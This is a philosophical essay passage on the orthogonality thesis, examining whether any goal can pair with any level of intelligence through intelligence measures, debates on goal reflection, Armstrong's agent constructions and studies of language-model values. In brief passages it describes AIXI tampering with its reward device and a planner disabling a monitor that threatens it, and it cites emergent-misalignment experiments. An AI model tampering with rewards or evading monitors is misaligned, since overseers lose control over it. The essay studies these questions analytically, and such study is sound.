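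*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) proves a more general result. It allows rewards from −1 to 1, with negative rewards as punishments, and uses a reference computer on which each environment is exactly as complex as the same environment with the sign of every reward flipped. Any agent whose actions don't depend on rewards then scores exactly 0. The sand-counter, for example, gains as much in an environment that rewards counting as it loses in the equally weighted environment that punishes counting.

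An agent that consistently seeks punishment has a negative score. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, observed that scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high, because inverting the rewards turns one kind of agent into the other. Alexander and Hutter therefore consider ignoring the minus sign, much as we might credit someone who gets every question wrong on a true-or-false test with knowing the answers. They say this would fit Bostrom's thesis better. Ignoring the sign gives the punishment-seeking agent a positive score, but the sand-counter still scores 0.

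The scores also depend on the reference computer. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that a suitable choice of computer can bring an agent's score as close as we like to its performance in any single environment. If we gave counting sand a weight of 0.97 and the other three activities 0.01 each, the sand-counter would score 0.97 and the reward-seeker would still score 0.8. Alexander and Hutter's symmetry prevents this, since the environment that punishes counting would have to get the same weight.

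We could judge each agent by its own goals instead. Robert Sternberg, a psychologist whom Legg and Hutter quote, defines intelligence as skill at achieving whatever you want to attain in your life. The sand-counter does very well by this definition, but so does an agent that wants only to stay where it is, even though that takes no skill.

Another option is to measure prediction. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) discusses a proposal that for AI systems, accurate prediction is equivalent to achieving goals, and objects that this assumes each system has a single goal. A test of prediction also faces the problem of indifference because, as Alexander and Hutter note, an agent that deliberately predicts wrongly does worse than one that guesses blindly.

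All these tests need an agent that tries. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent without any objective might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but say that its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) likewise describes as inconceivable any measurement of intelligence in an agent with no goal-driven behaviour. These are limits on measurement, and an ability can exist even if nobody can measure it, just as a locksmith who has lost all interest in opening locks may still know how to open them.

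### What an agent would achieve if it had the goal

The locksmith example suggests a better definition, based on what an agent would achieve if it had a given goal. *General agents contain world models* (2025) uses a definition of this kind. Its agents receive a goal as input and choose actions based on it. An agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to a certain depth, its chance of success is close enough to that of the best possible agent. Depth is roughly the number of simpler goals the agent must achieve in sequence. With a permitted failure rate of 0.1, for example, an agent must succeed at least 72% of the time at a goal that the best possible agent would achieve 80% of the time.

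On this definition, the sand-counter could be highly intelligent, as long as it would stack bricks well if it wanted to. But the definition seems to make free pairing automatically true. If an agent is competent at every goal in some set, and giving it a goal makes that its final goal, then each goal in the set can be paired with that level of competence.

But no definition can establish that such agents could exist, which is the interesting claim. Suppose that nothing could plan well unless it loved truth for its own sake. Giving a good planner the sole final goal of counting sand would then ruin its planning, so no agent could be competent at a set of goals that included this one. Free pairing would have no counterexample at that level of intelligence, but only because no agent could reach that level.

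We also can't hold the planner's abilities fixed while imagining that it wants to count sand, because that assumes its abilities don't depend on its goals.

Some definitions connect intelligence with having goals in general. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) lists motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes and learning from experience, and argues that an agent with all four is intelligent according to five established definitions. This makes motivation part of a sufficient condition for intelligence, which is a weaker claim than that intelligence requires motivation. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) goes further and lists the ability to generate one's own goals as a requirement. Neither condition specifies a particular goal, so an agent that came to want sand counted could in principle meet both.

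### Representing what a goal is about

An agent needs some understanding of what its goal is about. A machine that merely pushes sand into heaps, for example, doesn't have the goal of counting the grains. The understanding required depends on the goal. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) observes that an agent can pursue one simple goal directly without complex representations, while more complex goals take longer to describe.

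*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) defines goals as representations that control rational behaviour and combine with new knowledge about the world, so a label alone does not give an agent a goal. If an agent wants to count the sand on a beach and learns that the tide will move the sand, it should combine the goal with this fact to form a new plan. An agent with only a habit of walking along the beach with a counter would carry on as before.

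However, an agent can understand something without wanting to use it for any particular purpose. For example, a doctor and a poisoner may understand the same toxin equally well but have different goals.

An agent might still lose some goals by understanding more. For centuries people tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a compass and straightedge. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that this is impossible. Someone who understands the proof can still wish it were possible, but she is certain that every plan would fail, so the wish gives her no reason to prefer one plan to another. If a final goal has to guide an agent's decisions, a good enough mathematician could not have this one. This is an exception to free pairing, but it covers only goals that depend on a mistake, which the goal of counting sand does not.

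In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) propose a closer connection between goals and representation. Standard models of learning from reward describe the situations an agent can be in separately from how good those situations are. Amir and colleagues argue that both descriptions could arise together from the agent's goal. They take inspiration from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that we put different things under one concept because they serve the same purpose. If you want a drink, for example, various objects count as cups.

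In their theory, an experience is a sequence of actions and observations, and a goal ranks probability distributions over experiences. If the goal ranks two distributions equally, they belong to the same "telic state". Suppose there are six routes from your home to the park. If you care only about getting there, all six belong to one telic state. If you also want coffee, and only some routes pass your favourite café, the routes divide into two telic states.

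This connection is necessary within the theory, but only because the theory defines telic states as the ties in a goal's ranking, so they aren't distinct from the goal. They also aren't a cognitive capacity. Someone who doesn't want coffee may know exactly which routes pass the café. For simplicity, Amir and colleagues assume that the agent has a fixed model of its environment and don't address how it acquires one. Their theory therefore gives no reason to think that an agent needs a particular goal to have a good model.

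Even if dividing up experience in a certain way were a capacity, it would not determine the agent's goal. A man who is giving up coffee and wants to avoid the café groups the routes as the coffee-drinker does, but prefers the other group. The same telic states can be ranked in different ways: two states in 2 ways, three in 6 and four in 24. The theory does suggest that an agent with no preferences would have no reason to distinguish between experiences, but that would link representation only to having some goal, rather than to any particular one.

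The biological evidence that Amir and colleagues cite supports a causal connection. Some cells in the hippocampus, a brain region that helps animals find their way, respond especially to an animal's goal locations. What an animal wants evidently affects how it represents its surroundings, and probably what it learns about them. A follower of Hume can accept this causal connection. Showing a necessary one would require arguing that no possible mind could represent its surroundings that well without wanting the same things.

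*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* also provides evidence of a contingent link. It argues that an organism needs values to determine what is relevant, because otherwise it would have far too many possibilities to consider. A game of chess with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns could go in 30^60 ways, or about 4 × 10^88. Any agent needs a way to ignore most possibilities, but wanting to count sand would also provide one, by making some things relevant, such as tides, tools and people with diggers.

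### Reflecting on one's goals

People can also ask whether their goals are worth having. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that this ability creates a dilemma for people who use Bostrom's thesis to warn about AI. They distinguish instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal, from general intelligence, which includes the ability to reconsider what the problem is and which goals matter. A foot soldier uses the first kind to work out how to follow an order, while a general uses the second when deciding to lose a battle to win the war.

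Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental intelligence can go with any goal. But they argue that a system that can only find good moves in a game would not be the uncontrollable superintelligence people fear. To become that, it would have to think about things outside the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. They find it arbitrary to suppose that it could have this thought but not the thought that some things matter more than winning.

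Their argument about general intelligence threatens free pairing if we set it out like this:

1. A general superintelligence can do whatever human beings can do intellectually, and do it better.
2. Human beings can reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones.
3. So a general superintelligence can do this too.
4. Any agent that can do this much better than we can would give up a goal such as making as many paperclips as possible.
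5. So no general superintelligence could keep that goal.

Müller and Cannon support the third step by pointing out that people sometimes revise their goals after reflection. This doesn't support the fourth step, because people also sometimes reflect carefully and still keep goals that others find absurd. An agent that can change its goal may never do so, and free pairing requires only one possible agent that keeps its goal.

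*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) uses "intelligence" for pursuing a goal well and "wisdom" for asking whether the goal is worth pursuing. This distinction clarifies the terms but leaves open whether an agent with both abilities could care only about paperclips.

Olle Häggström replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, but denies that it would then give up a goal like making paperclips. His argument has these steps:

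1. All reasoning serves some goal.
2. To decide whether to change its final goal, an agent needs a standard for comparing goals, and until it changes, that standard is the goal it already has.
3. By the standard of making paperclips, adopting another goal is nearly always worse, because it would lead to fewer paperclips.
4. So an agent with this goal would nearly always keep it.

There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offers 10^17 paperclips if it agrees. The paperclip maker changes its goal because doing so will result in more paperclips.

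Müller and Cannon would deny the second premise, since they think an agent can see that one goal is better than another without using its current goal as the standard. They suggest that denying this amounts to relativism, the view that any goal is as good as any other, and complain that people who warn about AI neither state nor defend that assumption. But Häggström doesn't need to assume relativism, because there could be a correct standard for judging goals that a paperclip maker understands but never uses to decide what to do.

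Häggström also argues that being able to consider a thought differs from being able to conclude that it is true. A more intelligent agent, for example, is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. He suggests that an AI that wants only to win at Go would similarly reject the thought that keeping promises is better than breaking them, other things being equal, because it would take "better" to mean "leads to more wins". This is unconvincing, since a superintelligent AI could surely understand what we mean by "better". He is more persuasive when he answers that the AI could agree that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments and still not care.

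Häggström concedes that his reply fails if three disputed claims are all true: that there is an objectively correct morality, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and that any such agent that knows it must act on it. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maker couldn't realise that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that an agent that changed its goal for this reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal, only something like "make paperclips until a worthier goal turns up". He admits that this is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent could have a final goal it wouldn't give up in this way, which is what his opponents doubt.

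Dung's reply concedes more to Müller and Cannon. He allows that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at working out what it morally ought to do. His argument can be put as follows:

1. An agent can judge that its goal is bad without wanting to change it.
2. Only what serves an agent's existing goals can motivate it to change them.
3. If an agent's only final goal is to make paperclips, changing that goal will rarely serve it.
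4. So the agent could judge its goal to be bad and keep it.

In Dung's example, someone who wants her football team to win has a reason to keep that desire, because without it she might join the other side. His argument works even if there is an objective morality that every superintelligence knows, so it relies on fewer assumptions than Häggström's.

Michael Smith would reject the second premise, because he thinks reasoning from beliefs alone can produce a new desire. Moral internalists reject the first, at least for moral judgements. Strong internalism holds that nobody can sincerely judge that she ought to do something without being at all motivated to do it. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 41% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 45% the opposite view.

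Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Most internalists accept that a professor could write excellent papers on ethics and give good moral advice without being moved by any of it, but they deny that the professor is making genuine moral judgements. If general intelligence includes making such judgements, a paperclip maker that doesn't care about morality is not generally intelligent. But this would be a verbal limit, like the one on calling a transplanted brain state a desire. The agent could still predict and plan just as well, and could tell us accurately what we would call wrong.

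Dung gives a weaker explanation of why people revise their final goals when a superintelligence might not. He suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. But people seem to want many other things for their own sake, such as knowledge or the welfare of their children. He also says that AI systems may differ from us in this respect, and this possibility is enough for free pairing.

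An ability that nobody could learn without certain values would be a more direct threat. Dung discusses Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may depend on each other. If so, it might be hard to remove an AI's sensitivity to ethics without damaging its general problem-solving. Dung notes that Railton doesn't claim every possible superintelligence would be moral. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks regardless of what we rewarded it for.

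Free pairing might still be true even if an agent could not learn to plan without curiosity. The agent might keep the ability after losing the curiosity, as people keep a language they learned only to pass an exam. A duplicate of a skilled planner would be able to plan without ever having learned to. To refute free pairing, an opponent would have to show that every possible agent with both the ability and the goal would lose the ability if it lost the goal.

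## Showing that the pairs exist by describing how to build them

A defender of free pairing can show that a goal and a level of intelligence can go together by describing a possible agent that has both, such as one that plans superbly and cares only about counting sand. Similarly, one working bridge shows that bridges of its length are possible, even without a general theory of materials. The defender doesn't have to show that the goal and the capacity are distinct existences, because even things that overlap can occur together.

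The description has to be detailed enough to rule out a hidden impossibility, such as gold with atomic number 78. Anything that fits the description must also be highly intelligent and really have the goal.

### AIXI and its reward signal

Stuart Armstrong begins his 2013 argument with AIXI, an idealised agent defined by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate and that fits what it has observed, giving more weight to simpler ones, as the Legg–Hutter measure does. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that it will also choose as well as possible later. It then observes the result and repeats the process.

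Armstrong pairs a reward signal with any goal we can measure. For example, a device on Boracay could send AIXI one unit of reward for each grain of sand the device counts. AIXI follows the same procedure whatever triggers the reward, and no other agent gets more reward, up to a finite constant.

In a 2012 draft, Armstrong wrote that AIXI works for any utility function, meaning any way of scoring states of the world. A commenter objected that AIXI can maximise only a signal that reaches its senses. The environments it considers may describe the world in completely different terms, so they may contain nothing labelled "sand" for a utility function to refer to. Armstrong accepted the correction, and the published paper refers to reward signals instead.

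This correction seriously weakens the argument. AIXI would count sand if that earned the most reward, but it would tamper with the device if that earned more. Changing what triggers the reward therefore changes AIXI's behavior without changing what it pursues for its own sake. We could define a similar agent that valued some other feature of its sense data, such as seeing blue, but that agent wouldn't want the sand itself to be counted either.

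Armstrong's other ideal agent is a supercomputer outside the universe that understands physics, calculates the future and advises an obedient agent inside. It does better here because it could predict what happens to the sand and not just to a signal. It would still have to recognise grains of sand in a description of particles, and Armstrong leaves such problems aside.

Neither agent could exist in our world. No program can carry out AIXI's calculations exactly, however long it runs. Computable approximations such as AIXItl, which limits the length and running time of the programs it considers, still need an enormous amount of computing power.

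### From ideal agents to physical ones

To show that such agents could exist in our world, Armstrong imagines an AIXI-like super-agent with some goal G, which it pursues by designing the physically possible AI that would best achieve G. Armstrong concludes that this AI would be the intelligent agent we were looking for. The argument holds even though the super-agent is impossible, because a design that would work is possible whoever thinks of it.

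That last step is correct, but the argument depends on the assumption that the super-agent would succeed. If no physical system could combine high intelligence with G, even a perfect designer would find only mediocre designs for agents with G. Also, the best design for getting sand counted might be an agent with a different final goal. If loving truth made agents much better at planning, the super-agent might build an agent that loves truth and give it telescopes in exchange for counting sand.

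Armstrong also lists what someone must believe to deny that an efficient physical agent could have G. They must believe that a human society with huge resources and a million years could not design one, and that no training or evolutionary pressure could produce one. Because Armstrong treats the society itself as an agent, they must also believe that a wealthy society determined to achieve G would fail. It is hard to believe that people could not organise themselves to count sand, but they might do it for money or out of fear, in which case counting sand would not be their final goal.

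One of Armstrong's suggestions is to put the threat inside the agent. A simple monitor measures progress towards G and erases the rest of the AI, a capable planner, if progress stops. The planner wants above all to survive, so it works hard at G. Armstrong counts an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, and the whole system passes this test for G. But something can pass the test without having the goal. A marble in a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever we release it, and an agent that always ends up making ice cream may be doing so for the money. The planner would also stop working at G if it found a way to disable the monitor, and a more intelligent planner is more likely to find one.

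Armstrong says that his results make the orthogonality thesis more likely for agents we could build, but do not prove it. The thesis could fail if every superintelligence we designed ended up with one of a few goals, or if there were large categories of goals that none of them could have. He argues well against the first possibility. For this to happen, nearly all designers who wanted G would have to fail to stop their AI's goals from drifting, even if they tried hard and knew of the danger. He admits that this argument is weaker against the second possibility, which would be enough on its own to refute the thesis.

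A commenter on the draft suggested that an agent might need philosophical ability to improve itself beyond some point, and that this ability might also reliably lead it to one particular goal. Armstrong replied that we don't know enough about philosophy to rule this out or to call it likely. This is a fair answer to someone who expects all AIs to become moral, but to prove that a pair is possible, we need a design for an agent whose philosophical ability doesn't change its goal.

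### Acting on the answer to a question

Arbital offers a more direct argument. Suppose aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made. We would ask how many paperclips a given policy would produce, and how to find one that would produce a great many. Neither question would be especially hard for us. An agent that wanted paperclips could therefore answer the same questions and act on the answers without being paid.

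If that is right, the weak form of Arbital's thesis is true, since some such agent is possible. The strong form adds that the agent need not be more complicated or less efficient than others, or have any defect that stops it from reflecting on itself. If a superintelligence could achieve a result for pay, an agent that wanted the result for its own sake could achieve it at least as well. Both forms exclude goals that nobody could pursue effectively even for pay, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even.

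The story about the aliens doesn't establish either form by itself, because we bring our curiosity and our other goals to working out how to make paperclips. An opponent who thinks good planning depends on curiosity can agree that curious people could earn the money.

Arbital answers that an agent without curiosity can still investigate whatever is useful. If you can see that studying electromagnetism would lead to more paperclips, so can an agent at least as good as you at comparing policies. This is true, but the dispute is about whether an agent could become that good without curiosity. A curious agent might also spend less time deciding what to investigate.

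If we allow unlimited computing power, we can show that many of these pairs exist by describing a very crude planner. Given accurate rules for predicting its surroundings, the planner lists every possible sequence of actions, predicts the result of each, scores the results by how many grains of sand get counted, and carries out the sequence with the highest score. With 10 actions to choose from at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 sequences. A machine that checked a billion of them per second would take about 3,200 years, while a trillion such machines would take a tenth of a second. To get a paperclip maker instead, we change only the scoring rule.

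This planner has no curiosity and receives no reward signal. It supports the weak form well for any goal it can score, because we can follow every step and see that none requires a different goal. The planner finds the best means to its end, which is roughly what Bostrom means by "intelligence", though an opponent could say that exhaustive search isn't real intelligence.

With 100 steps instead of 20, there would be 10^100 sequences, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Lewis's principle could help, because it implies that some world contains as many duplicates of ordinary computer parts as we like, if there is a possible spacetime with room for them. We would still have to assume that the parts work there as they do here, but this is a much more modest use of the principle than separating goals from capacities.

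The strong form is harder to establish because it concerns efficiency. In a comment on the Arbital page, the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked whether "arbitrarily powerful" agents include a dumb search with vast computing power. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that the thesis requires a paperclip maximiser to be about 95% as efficient at thinking as any other agent with the same resources. He was 99% confident that such a maximiser was possible. Christiano replied that if 50% efficiency were enough, he would call the thesis very likely, but he would still think 99% confidence was far too high.

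The page reports that, as of early 2017, the most advanced designs for agents that could reflect on themselves and keep their goals had running times roughly doubly exponential in the size of the propositions they considered. If the time were exactly 2^(2^n) steps, a proposition of size 5 would take about 4 billion steps and one of size 6 about 18 billion billion. These designs work for any utility function, so Arbital challenges opponents to explain why we could make them efficient only for some goals. The challenge is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that the designs could be made efficient for every goal.

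Arbital also considers whether such arguments would prove that a brilliant mind could think that 2 + 2 = 5. An argument from the number of possible minds might. If a million bits specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and one could argue from that number that almost any kind of mind is among them. The argument from designs is better because we have designs that leave the goal open, but no simple and effective design that leaves the answer to 2 + 2 open. The crude planner, for example, uses arithmetic in all its predictions, so an arithmetic mistake would ruin them, but it uses the goal only to score what it has already predicted.

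### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe agents in a way that separates goals from skill completely. They use three definitions:

- A reward function, R, gives every action in every situation a number from −1 to 1.
- A policy, π, specifies which action the agent takes in each situation.
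- A planner, p, turns any reward function into a policy, so p(R) = π.

The planner contains all the agent's skill and all its biases. Every planner can, by definition, be paired with every reward function. If there are finitely many situations and actions, and later rewards count for steadily less, every reward function also has a best policy. A perfect planner is therefore mathematically possible, and it can be paired with any goal that a reward function can express.

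This makes it look too easy to pair any planner with any reward function. A planner can be any function from reward functions to policies, including one that returns a paperclip-making policy for every reward function. We can pair that planner with a reward function for counting sand, but the pair describes an agent that makes paperclips and has no interest in sand.

Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether we can infer what people want from what they do. They proved that behaviour alone is never enough, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The simplest example reverses both the planner and the reward function. The reversed planner, −p, does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite, so −p(R) = p(−R). The reversed pair therefore produces the same policy as the original pair, since −p(−R) = p(R).

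Suppose an agent is either on the beach or at home, and has two possible actions in each place:

| Situation | Action | R | −R |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the beach | Count sand | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| On the beach | Swim | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| At home | Go to the beach | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| At home | Sleep | 0.2 | −0.2 |

Given R, a planner that always chooses the action with the highest number goes to the beach when it is at home and counts sand when it is on the beach. Given −R, a planner that always chooses the lowest number does the same, since −0.6 is lower than −0.2 and −0.9 is lower than −0.1. We could describe the agent as very good at getting sand counted or as very bad at avoiding it, so its behaviour doesn't determine how skilled it is or what it wants.

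Preferring the simpler description doesn't help, because we can turn either pair into the other by adding two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a reasonable description of a human would be more complex than some absurd ones. It would have to include, for example, exactly how much an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate and for wine. They conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and how rational they are. Lewis's principles for interpreting Karl were assumptions of this kind.

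This result makes it harder to discover an agent's goals, but it does little to weaken the case for free pairing. A company that maximises its profits and one that minimises its losses may be doing the same thing. Similarly, the two descriptions in the table may differ only in notation, unless something else about the agent makes −R what it wants. We also know that the crude planner chooses by comparing how many grains get counted in each result, which is a good reason to call counting sand its goal.

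### Settings and parts

A reward function can vary freely in a description without being a separate part of the thing described, just as the temperature of a gas can. Armstrong makes a similar point about utility functions. If programmers write a utility function into an AI and the AI acts on it, they can replace it with another, so the thesis is trivially true for that AI. But a utility function may only summarise an agent's preferences without being a separate part of the agent, and Armstrong mentions neural networks and human beings as possible examples.

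Suppose we use R to calculate the policy in the table, then build an agent that stores only the resulting instructions to count sand when on the beach and go to the beach when at home. No part of this agent contains R.

We can't use Lewis's principle to swap this agent's goal for another, because it has no separate goal to remove. We can still get an agent that prefers swimming by calculating a policy from a different reward function. So the method of describing agents can work even when the goal and the capacity are not distinct parts. It is doubtful whether an agent that only looks up its next action has a final goal, so the crude planner, which compares results, is a better example.

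### If some beliefs can motivate

Bostrom lists three ways in which his thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs motivate by themselves. The first is that an agent could have a standing desire strong enough to override them. If believing that cruelty is bad always gives an agent some motive to prevent it, a much stronger desire to count sand would still override that motive whenever the two conflicted. But when two ways of counting sand were equally good, the agent would choose the less cruel one. Counting sand would then be its main final goal but not its only one, whereas in Bostrom's example it is the only one.

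The second, more promising possibility is that even the highest intelligence does not require beliefs that motivate by themselves. To predict what people will do, an agent needs to know what they think is good, but it doesn't have to agree. An anthropologist can predict which foods a community will refuse without believing that it is wrong to eat them. An opponent would have to show that some task requires holding a moral belief, not just knowing that other people hold it.

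Third, Bostrom suggests that a highly intelligent system might be so alien that nothing in it works like a belief or a desire. His thesis would then hold if people could build such a system to pursue any given goal. The suggestion assumes that they could, which is the point that needs proof. It also fits badly with Lewis's view that a desire is whatever state plays a certain causal role. If some state in the system plays roughly that role, the system has desires, however strange its construction. It is unclear why we should say that a system without any such state has a goal.

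### What trained models can tell us

Recent experiments have tested whether language models' values change with capability or narrow training. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and found that models with higher scores on a test of general knowledge had more similar values. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models came closer to human judgements about moral dilemmas. But Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, found that coherence did not simply increase with size. They made 100 sets of seven statements, ordered from least to most desirable, and tested whether models were steadily more likely to choose the more desirable statements over a fixed alternative. Without extended reasoning, the smallest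 of three GPT-5.4 models passed 25.3% of these tests, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight models on 13 narrow datasets, such as insecure code and bad financial advice, and then tested them on unrelated topics. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, but Llama-3.3-70B's rate of bad behaviour rose on average 31% of the way to the maximum, while its score on capability tests fell by only 1.7 percentage points.

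Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the similar values they found come from the models' overlapping training data. The similarity does not show that capability requires those values. If all the best pianists in a town had the same teacher, they might all love Chopin, but that wouldn't mean that playing well requires loving Chopin. Even a perfect correlation between capability and certain values, across every model anyone ever trains, would leave open whether a capable model could have different values.

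A lack of correlation wouldn't refute a necessary connection either. The connection might begin only at a level of intelligence that no model in the study had reached. Or every model might already have the goal. For example, if planning required some curiosity, all the planners in a study would be curious, and the researchers would find no correlation between planning ability and whether a model was curious.

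Individual cases are more informative, because a single exception refutes a claim of necessity. Llama-3.3-70B kept nearly all its measured capability after its behaviour changed, so that level of capability does not require its original behaviour. This evidence is imperfect, because the share of its answers that were coherent fell by 11 percentage points. In another case, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing one pattern of internal activity during narrow training cut the rate of broadly bad answers from 27.7% to zero, while average coherence rose from 85.9 to 96.3.

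These cases show that a model's behavior can change greatly without a comparable loss of ability. But a tendency to give bad answers is not a final goal, and we could not transplant a pattern of activity spread across a network as we could a separate part. All of these results are also consistent with the view that only much more intelligent agents must have certain goals.
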